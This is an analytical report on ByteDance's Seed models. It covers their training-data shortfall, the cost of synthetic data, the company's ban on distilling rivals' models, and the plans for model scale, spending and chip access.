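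Meta's Llama 3 team (2024) fitted a different kind of law, for how best to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. For Meta's budget, the optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55T tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 410T tokens. ByteDance is unlikely to build a dense model that large, and for a mixture of experts it isn't obvious whether N in the formula should be the active or the total parameter count. If N were the active count, and that were 50 billion, the size term with the 2022 constants would be 0.094, more than the data term at 20T tokens. Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 found that adding experts lowers the loss even when the number of active parameters stays the same, so the right value of N lies between the two counts.

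Meanwhile, the frontier labs have been progressing faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since early 2026, seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025. 机器之心 reported that Anthropic's loss, on the company's own measure, was 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025, then dropped to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. This makes it harder to read Zhang's remark as being only about token counts, because ByteDance could match its rivals' 200T tokens and still lack the methods that make their training efficient. Zhu said that the loss of Seed's internal models has also fallen fairly fast this year, but gave no numbers.

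A shortage of pre-training data also does not affect post-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. OpenAI's o3 had a worse pre-training loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored higher on Anthropic's combined index of ability (149 against 137). Seed could make up some of its deficit through reinforcement learning, but its rivals also use it heavily, so ByteDance would have to be better at it than they are.

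### What synthetic data costs

If half of the frontier labs' tokens are synthetic, ByteDance needs to generate a huge amount of text to match them. A developer typically starts from documents or problems, has a model rewrite or solve them, and discards whatever is wrong, repetitive or dull. Programs can check some of the results, for example by running code, and other models can grade the rest. Zhu estimated that getting 100T usable tokens might require generating 1,000T.

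Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, against six for training on it, because training also has to work out how to change each parameter. For a model with 50 billion active parameters the sums are:

- Generating 1,000T tokens: 2 × 5×10^10 × 10^15 = 10^26 operations
- Training on 200T tokens: 6 × 5×10^10 × 2×10^14 = 6×10^25 operations

Generating the synthetic half of the dataset would thus take more computing power than training the model on the whole dataset and, by McCandlish's figure, more than the entire training of most of this year's Claude models. Kaplan acknowledged that labs still need vast computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even when single training runs stay below 10^26 operations. Comparing training runs alone therefore understates how much computing power a follower needs.

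The job would cost about $185 million, a large sum but affordable for ByteDance. This estimate assumes a price of $2 per chip-hour and a chip that peaks at 10^15 operations a second and manages 30% of that in practice. At that rate, the job would take about 93 million chip-hours, or three months on 43,000 chips.

This estimate depends most on the share of generated text that is good enough to use. If only one token in 20 were, ByteDance would have to generate 2,000T tokens, which would take twice the compute. A generator with 10 billion active parameters would need only a fifth of the compute, but a small generator makes more mistakes. Generating text also tends to use chips less efficiently than training does, because a model writes its tokens one after another. ByteDance could, however, use the same tokens for more than one generation of models.

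Seed's weaker model puts it at a disadvantage in making synthetic data, because a lab with a stronger model can generate better text for its next model and discard less of it. Using a rival's model would solve that problem, but ByteDance has ruled it out. Zhu also credited the frontier labs with more know-how in making synthetic data, and ByteDance can rent chips more easily than it can acquire that know-how.

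ByteDance has published some evidence that synthetic data helps its models. It released two base versions of Seed-OSS, one pre-trained with synthetic instruction data and one without, and reported that the first did better on most benchmarks. *BeyondWeb*, a paper on generating pre-training data, describes diminishing returns from adding more text and reports that a well-designed synthetic dataset beat existing ones and made training faster. It also says that researchers poorly understand what makes synthetic data good. Nobody outside the frontier labs has publicly shown that 100T tokens of synthetic data are nearly as useful as 100T tokens of human writing, and Zhu's guess does not settle the question.

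### Whether Seed could manage with less

Some researchers would say that ByteDance should worry about the quality of its data rather than the amount. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the public datasets and model designs typical of each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Improvements in data reduced the computing power needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, while improvements in model design reduced it by a factor of only 3.7.

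Most of that gain must have come from better text, because the models were too small to train on much more text. With the experiment's largest budget of 10^19 operations, a model of 400 million parameters can train on about 4 billion tokens, less than half of even the 2019 dataset. ByteDance's experience with video also suggests that data quality matters. According to Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), a commentary that draws mostly on unnamed sources, too many low-quality short videos made Seedance "lazy", and it learned only the key frames. The company responded by buying high-quality film masters and employing 1,000 to 2,000 people to assess and clean its video data.

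Patel and Han doubt that their result carries over to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so every poor document displaces a better one. A large model has spare capacity and may learn more from a huge, uneven dataset than from a small, clean one. Their experiments were also ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations. Careful selection will help Seed and may explain part of its rivals' lead, but it probably can't make up for a severalfold difference in data volume at the scale ByteDance intends.

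A cheaper remedy is to use the same text several times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) tested this with models of up to 9 billion parameters and found that up to four passes over a dataset are almost as useful as the same number of new tokens. Further passes help less. By the paper's formula, four passes over 20T tokens are worth about 75T new tokens, ten passes are worth about 156T, and no number of passes is worth more than about 16 times the dataset's size.

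If that held for frontier models, Seed could make up most of a severalfold gap with computing power alone. It probably holds less well for them, since larger models memorise repeated text sooner. Patel and Han cite newer evidence that repeating a heavily filtered dataset dozens of times gives worse results than using a larger one of lower average quality. OpenAI and Anthropic can also repeat their data. Repetition is still the best reason to think that a fivefold or tenfold gap is less damaging than it sounds. It would not be enough for a company with 2T tokens, which could never get the equivalent of more than about 33T by repeating them.

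The frontier labs face their own limit, which is the amount of text people have written. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the world's stock of public human text is worth about 300T tokens, with a plausible range of 100T to 1,000T, after adjusting for poor text and useful repetition. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Z Finance gives the same figure and treats the stock as nearly used up. Zhu guesses that human writing makes up no more than 100T of the frontier labs' tokens. That would leave a lot of text unused, though much of it may be hard to obtain or not worth having.

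A fixed stock of human text should favour a follower, since ByteDance can collect what the leaders already have while they cannot keep adding more. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, reported in July 2024 that ByteDance's crawler had visited about 40% of the sites it protects, more than any other AI crawler. But a year later Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers, so a latecomer cannot simply repeat what the leaders did. The limit on human text has also pushed companies towards synthetic data, where the leaders have an advantage because their models are better.

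### Chinese text, user data and copyright

Chinese developers sometimes blame a lack of good text in their own language. Yu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCSG Chinese Corpus*, wrote that the scarcity of high-quality Chinese datasets often limits the performance of Chinese models, and offered four datasets to help. This scarcity handicaps start-ups that depend on public datasets, but it explains much less about ByteDance, which can also train on English and whose American rivals have no better supply of Chinese text. 杨 (2026), in *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争，但追平前沿最早要到 2029 年*, wrote instead that the difficulty is getting good multilingual text from outside China, because of problems with access and copyright. That was a journalist's explanation, and none of the accounts attributes it to Zhang.

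ByteDance also has private data that its rivals lack. If each of Doubao's 200 million daily users typed 100 tokens a day, they would produce about 7T tokens a year, more than half of what ByteDance used for Seed-OSS. But most of this text would be short, repetitive questions, and Doubao itself writes the longer part of each conversation. *小K快评：张一鸣的“差距说”，到底差在哪里？* (田, 2026), a commentary in the financial press, noted that ByteDance can buy computing power but has to license, clean and restructure data.

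The most valuable user data comes from people doing difficult work. Z Finance explained that public web pages contain the finished report, but a model also needs training data that shows how a doctor, lawyer or programmer interprets a vague request, makes a mistake and corrects it. A popular coding tool collects such data every day. According to the same article, Seed's early coding model was so weak that ByteDance's own teams did not want to use it, and the company's programming tool TRAE first ran on DeepSeek and Claude Code. A weak model attracts few expert users, and without their data it is harder to improve. Zhu said one of the frontier labs' advantages is that they get more high-value data back from users.

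ByteDance has tried to break this circle with its own businesses. Z Finance reported that it required its business units to adopt Seed this year. At the July meeting, Zhang proposed pooling the resources of Doubao, Volcano Engine (the cloud service) and Feishu (the office software) to build an advantage in computing power and data for programming, according to *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响* (陈 and 高, 2026). Volcano Engine may contribute less than its size suggests. People close to it told 陈 and 高 that image and video generation accounts for more than half of the tokens its customers consume, and language models for only a modest share.

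Using such data requires permission. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require developers to obtain training data lawfully, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information. Companies that buy office software are unlikely to want their documents used to train a public model. Some users of a personal agent might agree to share records of whole tasks, but the same rules would apply.

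Copyright can make human writing very expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 titles. A book of 100,000 words has roughly 130,000 tokens, so the settlement covered about 65 billion tokens. At that price, a trillion tokens of books would cost about $23 billion. The settlement compensated authors for piracy and is not a normal licence fee, but even at a hundredth of the price, buying trillions of tokens would strain most budgets. Developers will buy books for their quality but get most of their text from other sources.

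### How ByteDance is getting more data

Zhu said ByteDance has worked hard on its own data pipelines and on buying data legally, to support larger models. Zhu added that the experience of constructing and filtering data would be a foundation for the company's long-term research. The talk included no budget and no target for the number of tokens.

Reports on the company's organisation suggest that this is a recent priority. Z Finance wrote that several ByteDance teams used to buy data separately and ask for competing quotes, until the company merged them on 11 August into a department for AI data and safety. The department ranks alongside Seed and Douyin. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously ran TikTok's live-streaming business, where he managed tens of thousands of outside agencies. That background is unusual for the job, but it makes sense if the main task is to manage suppliers.

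A week later, Seed reorganised its foundation-model team and created four new units, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). Z Finance identified one of them as Pretrain Data, under Li Chenggang, who had built ByteDance's search system. The unit combines the text, code, image and speech data that separate groups had managed, so that researchers can test how changing one type affects the whole model. The central department finds and buys data, and Li's unit decides what goes into the model and in what proportions.

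According to Z Finance, ByteDance pays Chinese postgraduates 100 to 400 yuan an hour and foreign experts $50 to $250 an hour for data, and has set aside more than $10 million for programming data. It requires a return on every purchase. Some contracts give ByteDance exclusive use of a dataset, or even of a supplier's key staff, for a period.

Such spending cannot close the gap in volume. At $100 an hour, $10 million buys 100,000 hours of expert work. If an expert writes 1,000 words an hour, the result is about 130 million tokens, less than a millionth of 200T. Expert data is useful in post-training and as examples and tests for synthetic text, but ByteDance would still have to generate trillions of tokens of that text. The reported contracts are therefore better evidence that ByteDance is improving its data than that it is catching up in quantity. A published token count for the next Seed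 model would be much better evidence about quantity.

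## ByteDance's decision not to distil other labs' models

A company short of training data can have a stronger model write the missing text, which is a form of distillation. The strongest models belong to ByteDance's rivals, and ByteDance has decided not to distil them. In the December talk that 王 published in full, Zhu Wenjia conceded that distillation is the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within a few months, so the decision probably slows ByteDance down.

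### What counts as distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). In the original form of the method, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, the training program adds up the following over every possible next token v:

loss = −Σ p_teacher(v) × log p_student(v)

Pre-training uses the same formula, with a teacher probability of one for the token that comes next in the text and zero for all others. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives "so" a probability of 0.7 and "thus" 0.3, a student with the same probabilities has a loss of 0.61, and a student that gives each word 0.5 has a loss of 0.69.

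Companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only its text. An outsider can still collect many of its answers and train a student model on them as if people had written them. Over many samples, this brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The answers may include step-by-step reasoning, code and records of the teacher using software tools.

Labs also do this with their own models, training small, cheap models to imitate their large ones and having existing models write synthetic data for the next generation. According to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, Seed's researchers may use ByteDance's own models as teachers but not a competitor's, whether closed or open-weight. In the rest of this section, "distillation" means learning from a competitor's model.

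Some of a rival's output gets into training data unintentionally, because people post chatbot answers on the web. Hu Zhe (2026), in *张一鸣亲自拍板：字节大模型绝不蒸馏*, a commentary on the site Huxiu, notes that training data around the world already contains other companies' model output. If models had written 5% of a 20T-token web crawl, the crawl would contain 1T tokens of model output. But such text comes from many models, good and bad, and seldom includes their reasoning, so a model learns much less from it than from 1T tokens chosen from the output of one strong model.

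### Cases near the line

Data from suppliers is harder to classify. ByteDance pays outside experts and agencies for worked examples, and an expert paid by the hour can save effort by letting Claude write the answer. If ByteDance trains on that answer, its model learns from a rival's output, whether or not anyone at ByteDance knew. Whether this counts as distillation or contamination depends on whether it is judged by what the model learns or by what the company intended. ByteDance reportedly treated a similar case as a breach in 2023, when it tested samples of its models' outputs for similarity to GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who were secretly using GPT.

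A test like that proves little. A model may resemble GPT because its annotators cheated or because it was trained on a lot of GPT's text from the web. Suppliers can also rewrite what they copy. The practical protection is that these purchases are small, since a few hundred million copied tokens would not produce the jump in ability that makes distillation attractive.

ByteDance's own products raise a bigger problem because some have used rivals' models. The programming tool TRAE has run on Claude and DeepSeek's models, among others, and Doubao Work offers Moonshot's Kimi. Seed wants records of people using these tools, but a competitor's model wrote the replies in those conversations. Seed could train on the users' requests and corrections alone, though it would lose most of the completed work. None of the published accounts explains how ByteDance handles such records.

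A developer can also have a rival's model grade answers. The model being trained then learns the rival's preferences, even though it never sees text the rival wrote, because the grades decide which answers earn a reward. A grade is also an output, so a strict rule would forbid this too. Using a rival's model only to compare scores after training would be harmless, provided nobody feeds the results back into training.

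### The debates at Seed and Zhang's remark

The most detailed account of the policy is *字节Seed为什么不蒸馏别的模型？* by the journalist Luo Yihang (2026), who relied on unnamed people familiar with the discussions. In 2023, when ByteDance was just starting to work on language models, some engineers used GPT output in experiments with a small model. That April the company began checking how staff used GPT, and the model team then banned GPT-generated data from its training sets.

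Researchers kept asking for exceptions. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, some proposed using output from closed American models to improve Seed's reasoning. A year later, when American labs were installing Nvidia chips that Chinese companies could not buy, others argued that better data could make up for weaker hardware. Management refused both times, though support for the idea was growing.

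The argument peaked in July 2026, when Moonshot, a much smaller Chinese company, overtook Seed with the release of Kimi K3. This time researchers also suggested a compromise in which Seed would distil only open-weight models, which it could run on its own servers without breaking a seller's terms or opening accounts abroad. According to Luo, Zhang rejected this too and accepted that Seed would be behind for a while.

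Zhang's remark about rankings dates from the same month. The Information's *ByteDance's Founder Rules Out Distillation on AI Models* first reported the story on 5 August. According to DoNews's summary, two employees said Zhang spoke at a Seed all-hands meeting the month before, after other managers explained why the company would not distil. Zhang said ByteDance should be willing to give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals, which he did not specify. 银杏科技 dated the remarks to 6 August, but that was the day Chinese newspapers reported them.

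Those newspapers added the better-known sentence, that building models takes a long-term view and delayed gratification, and that ByteDance should not use others' outputs to gain a brief place in the rankings. The Paper published it, and 罗 (2026), *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*, carried it in The Beijing News in the same words that afternoon. Both credited a ByteDance insider. The matching wording suggests a common source, perhaps one with the company's approval, so the two reports are not independent confirmation. There is stronger evidence for the policy than for the sentence, because Zhu has publicly confirmed the policy.

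### Will there be anything left to copy?

Zhu gave two reasons, the first being that distillation may not keep working. Much of a reasoning model's value for distillation comes from the steps it writes before answering. Zhu expects these steps to become harder to read as models do more of their thinking in latent space, using internal numbers that are never turned into words. The text outsiders can still collect will look odd and be less useful for training another model, which would leave a company that had built its methods on distillation stuck.

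ByteDance has some reason to expect this change, because it is working on such models itself. Seed's Ouro models pass data repeatedly through the same layers, which lets them compute for longer without writing more text. A later design, Recycler, reuses a model's internal state to avoid losing information when that state is turned into words. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an architecture similar to Ouro's.

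The weak step in the argument is its assumption that a student model needs the teacher's reasoning. According to Luo, Seed's researchers had also wanted code, records of tool use and solutions to complex tasks. A company cannot hide these from its customers, because they are what the customers pay for. An agent that reasons in latent space while repairing a program still has to hand over the repaired program. The student would then have to work out the steps itself, which is harder than copying them but much easier than starting without a solution.

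Zhu's argument is also about the future, so it is a good reason not to depend on distillation in 2029 but a poor reason to refuse it in 2026. If distillation is losing its value, a company might want to use it now, while rivals' reasoning is still readable.

### What distilled data hides from researchers

Zhu considers the other reason more important. If Seed added several trillion high-quality distilled tokens in post-training, the model would quickly improve, but researchers could no longer tell how much of the improvement came from their own pre-training. Without that feedback, they couldn't build up a coherent method, and they would be unlikely to invent anything new without one. 邓 and 张's notes add that the team doesn't know how the rival constructed the data, so it can't learn from the data's design.

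In a hypothetical example, Seed tries two pre-training recipes and, after ordinary post-training, the resulting models score 50% and 56% on a 500-question test. That gap is nearly twice its standard error, which is reasonable evidence that the second recipe is better. After heavy distillation, the two models score 68% and 69%. The gap is then only a third of its standard error, and the researchers might easily choose the worse recipe for their next, far more expensive model.

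Seed can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. It can measure loss before post-training begins, and Zhu cited the falling loss of Seed's internal models as a sign of progress. However, pre-training loss is an imperfect guide to how good the finished model will be. Seed can also post-train two copies of each model, one with distilled data and one without, but the second copy takes computing power that Seed would rather spend elsewhere.

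The amount of distilled data also matters. Three trillion tokens is a quarter of what ByteDance used to pre-train Seed-OSS, and data on that scale would reshape almost any model. A few billion tokens, used to teach one skill, would hide much less. Zhu's argument therefore supports a strict limit on distillation more clearly than a complete ban.

The same objection applies to synthetic data from ByteDance's own models. ByteDance released Seed-OSS both with and without synthetic instruction data, explaining that such data might affect later research. Hu Zhe takes this to mean that ByteDance is wary even of its own models' output, but it also means that ByteDance uses that output. This differs from distilling other labs' models because, on the premise in 邓 and 张's notes, Seed knows how it made its own synthetic data and can change the recipe to see what happens.

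Some commentators, including Leiphone (2026) in *赌注十万亿*, also warn of model collapse, an argument that Zhu did not make. In model collapse, models trained repeatedly on model output lose the rare facts and unusual phrasing found in human writing. The effect is real, but researchers have shown that keeping the human text alongside the synthetic text largely prevents it. If model collapse were a decisive reason not to distil, it would also be a reason not to train on synthetic data, which the frontier labs are thought to use in huge quantities.

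### Distilling first and doing research later

ByteDance employees told The Information that colleagues saw the refusal to distil as one reason why Seed trailed its Chinese competitors. In early August, according to Leiphone, Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3 second in the world and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth, while Seed2.1 Pro came 21st. American labs or officials have accused both Moonshot and Alibaba of distillation.

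DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1 gives some idea of how much distillation can help. DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and it scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. A model of the same size and family, trained by large-scale reinforcement learning without distillation, scored 47.0%. DeepSeek concluded that distillation was economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing limits might still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

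A student model can outperform its teacher. If a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time, a developer who collects ten attempts at each problem will have at least one correct solution for 99% of them. A program discards the wrong solutions, so the student trains on more accurate work than the teacher usually produces. Reinforcement learning can then improve the student further. This works for mathematics and code, where programs can check the answers, but much less well for legal opinions or research plans.

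Distillation also does not seem to rule out original research. DeepSeek, which Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude, developed ByteDance's idea of Hyper-Connections (several parallel streams of information through a network) into a design it used in its V4 models. If the accusation is true, distilling did not stop DeepSeek from doing inventive work, though if it is false, DeepSeek is no longer an example of the benefits of distillation. Either way, its record gives little support to the fear that a lab must choose between distillation and original research.

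Distillation can shorten ByteDance's lag, but it can't by itself produce a model that equals OpenAI's and Anthropic's best on the same day. Developers can start distilling a model only once it is available, and they then need months to collect data and train their own. Meanwhile the original model's owner is building the next one, and may already be using one that it has not released. If Zhang's 2029–2030 goal is to match OpenAI and Anthropic by inventing as much as they do, experience gained in 2026 may be worth more than a better ranking.

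Seed could try to do both, with a distilled model for customers and a separate line for research, but it would be hard to protect the research line from managers who want quick results. Zhang Chi, who worked on mathematics at Seed from 2025 to 2026, told Che in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that team leaders concentrated on the benchmarks they were responsible for, and that a poor result could affect a researcher's evaluation. Under that pressure, a team that was allowed to distil would be tempted to use distillation for everything. The best argument for a complete ban is probably that it is easier to enforce than a limit.

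### American accusations and ByteDance's exposure

In 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai of using large numbers of accounts to collect Claude's outputs for training. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had improperly used Anthropic's latest model to train Kimi K3. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic's accusations had led to threats of American sanctions, but that Anthropic had not accused ByteDance.

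Beijing replied that the United States was pursuing "AI hegemonism", according to the news digest *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation, The Paper reports*. Among Chinese commentators, Luo called the claim against DeepSeek one-sided and unproven, and Leiphone pointed to Anthropic's own use of pirated books. Leiphone's complaint about consistency is fair, but it doesn't show whether the accused companies distilled Claude.

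A lab that distils a closed model can breach the provider's terms, lose its account and face a lawsuit. OpenAI, for example, forbids customers from using its output to develop competing models. Sanctions would be much worse, because an American trade blacklisting can require suppliers to obtain a licence before selling the company American technology, and financial sanctions can cut it off from banks. ByteDance has more to lose than Moonshot or DeepSeek, because it earns much of its money abroad and has spent years fighting American attempts to ban TikTok or force its sale. 钛媒体's commentary on the November meeting also mentions compliance costs and damage to the brand.

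People close to ByteDance told The Information that its history with Washington was one reason for the ban. Luo's sources said TikTok had almost no influence on the decision, and Liang told staff on 6 August that talk of outside pressure was guesswork. The April 2023 rule predates the present dispute, but it followed a check on how staff were using GPT, which suggests that OpenAI's terms were a concern from the start.

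Hu Zhe argues that fear of America can't explain the ban because it also covers Chinese open-weight models, which carry no such risk. Kratsios's accusation weakens that argument. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's output, a Seed model distilled from Kimi K3 would have learned indirectly from Claude, and American officials could treat ByteDance as a beneficiary. Zhang may well have made the decision for technical reasons, but it is also the safest policy for TikTok's owner, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive mattered.

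### Whether ByteDance follows its own rule

The best-documented case counts against ByteDance. *ByteDance is secretly using OpenAI's tech to build a competitor* (The Verge, December 2023) drew on internal documents and described the company as relying on OpenAI's models in nearly every phase of its language-model project, including training. ByteDance replied that it had used GPT-generated data for annotation early on and had removed it from the training data around mid-2023. OpenAI suspended the company's account while it investigated. Luo's description of a few engineers experimenting with a small model is much milder than The Verge's, but even by its own account, ByteDance removed the data only some time after the April rule.

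An unnamed executive at another large Chinese technology company told Leiphone that ByteDance distilled other labs' models at first and that Zhang later decided against it. This is hearsay, but it is consistent with what ByteDance has admitted about 2023.

There is little evidence about current practice. According to Luo, Seed explicitly banned distilling Kimi K3 and other open-weight models after the July meeting, and it uses checks on API calls (requests that programs send to a model) to find offenders. These checks should catch staff who send large numbers of requests to Claude through company systems. They are less useful against a researcher running an open-weight model on an internal server, unless ByteDance also monitors what runs on its own servers.

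Anthropic can search its own records and has named five other Chinese developers but not ByteDance, which is modest evidence that ByteDance did not distil other labs' models. ByteDance could still have used Claude undetected or used other companies' models. Seed's low ranking is also to be expected if it did not distil, but a lab can distil and still build a mediocre model.

Zhu is the most important named source because he is responsible for post-training, where distilled data would help most. He is also a manager defending company policy, and in his talk he gave the reasons for the decision but did not explain how ByteDance enforces it. Zhang Chi's published description of the benchmark race shows why staff might want to break the rule, but it is not evidence that they did. No outside auditor has reported on Seed's training data, and the detailed accounts of the ban come from unnamed sources.

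## Model size, chips, money and staff

ByteDance's alternative to distillation is to build a much larger model of its own. On 7 August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had begun pre-training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, over three times as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Three people with knowledge of the matter said the work was at an early stage, according to 凤凰网科技's *外媒：字节跳动训练10万亿参数超大模型 堪比Anthropic最先进系统* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and ByteDance did not immediately respond to its request for comment, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale*.

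### The 10-trillion-parameter model

If outside estimates are right, the model could be slightly larger than Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the figures for Mythos and Fable are industry guesses.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Planned Seed model | ByteDance | up to 10 trillion |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | about 8 trillion (estimate) |
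| Fable 5 | Anthropic | about 5 trillion (estimate) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | Alibaba | 2.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion |

A day before the Financial Times story, LatePost reported that ByteDance was discussing a model of more than 5 trillion parameters. Xiang Liang, who heads Seed's Foundation team, would lead the project. The market had responded weakly to Seed2.0 in February, and ByteDance employees told LatePost that many Seed teams had spent the first half of the year reconsidering their work. One reason for the plan was that jumping straight to a model several times larger than its rivals' might put Seed ahead, while competing at existing sizes would keep it behind. Someone close to Seed compared the plan to a gamble.

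LatePost and the Financial Times published their stories a day apart, but LatePost described a discussion and the Financial Times described a training run. OODA Loop relayed that ByteDance would settle the exact size only at a later stage, which may reconcile the two accounts. Developers normally fix the number of parameters before the main run begins, because changing it midway is awkward, so the "early stage" of August may have consisted of smaller trial runs.

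Little news of the model has appeared since. A run of three to six months that started in early August would end between early November and early February, so the model isn't late yet. 钛媒体 wrote on 19 November, in the commentary *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图*, that the model was still in pre-training, but cited only foreign press reports. In the December speech that 王 published, Zhu Wenjia said that ByteDance wants Seed's next-generation base model to have more parameters, but he gave no number or date.

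### What the parameter count means

A count of 10 trillion parameters is a good guide to the memory a model needs but a much poorer guide to the computation, because the model is probably a mixture of experts, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2 activates 3.2% and DeepSeek-V3 about 5.5%. At those rates, a 10-trillion-parameter model would have between 320 billion and 550 billion active parameters. ByteDance could choose a much lower share, and no published account gives the figure.

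The whole model has to fit in memory even if most of it is idle at any moment. At one byte per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 10 terabytes, or the memory of 71 Nvidia H200 chips, not counting the memory it needs to process text. Kimi K3 would need 20 chips. Training takes more memory because the usual method stores about 16 bytes per parameter. For 10 trillion parameters, that comes to 160 terabytes, or the memory of more than 1,100 H200s.

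Training cost depends on the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. The table below is again based on the assumptions that a chip-hour costs $2, chips run at 30% of their peak of 10^15 operations a second, and each training run lasts 150 days.

| Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Chips needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 20T | 6.0×10^24 | 1,500 | $11 million |
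| 50 billion | 200T | 6.0×10^25 | 15,400 | $111 million |
| 320 billion | 20T | 3.8×10^25 | 9,900 | $71 million |
| 320 billion | 200T | 3.8×10^26 | 99,000 | $711 million |

So training a model of the same headline size could take 1,500 chips or 99,000. ByteDance could pay for any of these runs. The most expensive would take almost 4 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic's chief architect says most of this year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26.

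A larger model isn't necessarily better, since it also needs more data and sound training methods. In April 2025 Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly 2 trillion parameters that was still in training, but never released it. Seed also had trouble when it trained a new Doubao model in the second half of 2025. The run became unstable as the model grew, and at one point could barely continue. Several teams spent about three months changing the architecture and the data before Seed could release version 2.0, according to *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a December article in 雷峰网 (Leiphone). A similar delay to a model several times larger would occupy thousands of scarce chips while teams fixed the problems.

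ByteDance also has an encouraging precedent for building larger models. In late 2025 Zeng Yan, a young researcher on the Seedance team, argued for a video model of at least 200 billion parameters when colleagues thought 100 billion safer. Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed, backed the larger plan at a formal review, and Seedance 2.0 succeeded, though ByteDance had an exceptional supply of video to train it on. Zhu argued for larger language models because small ones, he said, may handle everyday requests well but have a low ceiling on rare and difficult tasks.

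### What ByteDance is spending

The $70 billion figure in accounts of the November meeting is an upper limit for one year. 鞭牛士Bianews' *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), a Chinese summary of an August Bloomberg report, said ByteDance was considering raising its 2026 capital spending to that level, more than twice the 2025 total. ByteDance had also discussed spending $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stayed good. In May, Feng's *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) had reported a much smaller increase, so the plan grew quickly over the summer.

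Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend up to $725 billion in 2026, according to the same Bloomberg report. ByteDance's upper figure is about a tenth of that, and a little under half of Meta's budget alone, which Fortune in October put at up to $145 billion. These comparisons are only a rough guide to the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, because those two rent much of their computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also serve thousands of other customers. ByteDance's budget also has to cover TikTok, Douyin, its cloud business and the 200 million people who use Doubao every day.

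ByteDance can afford to keep spending, but AI spending has begun to reduce its profit. Net profit for the first half of 2026 fell by a single-digit percentage to $20 billion while revenue rose by around 30%, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. At that rate, annual profit would be $40 billion, well short of $70 billion, although the company can also draw on savings and on cash that accounting profit leaves out.

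Banks have been keen to lend ByteDance the rest. It began raising a $20 billion loan in July and had secured $29.6 billion by September (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year*). The loan runs for three years, with an option to extend it to five. ByteDance intends to use the money mainly for general corporate purposes, so not all of it will go into data centres.

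Even the most expensive run in the table above would cost about 1% of $70 billion, so most of the money has to go on other things, such as serving users, running experiments and generating synthetic data. LatePost, which 钛媒体 cited in November, found that ByteDance no longer had enough computing power to keep many lines of AI research going at once. ByteDance has more trouble getting the right chips than paying for them.

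### Which American chips it can buy

American export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Selling a Chinese company a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more requires a licence. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider licences case by case for chips that score below 21,000 and whose memory can move less than 6,500 gigabytes a second.

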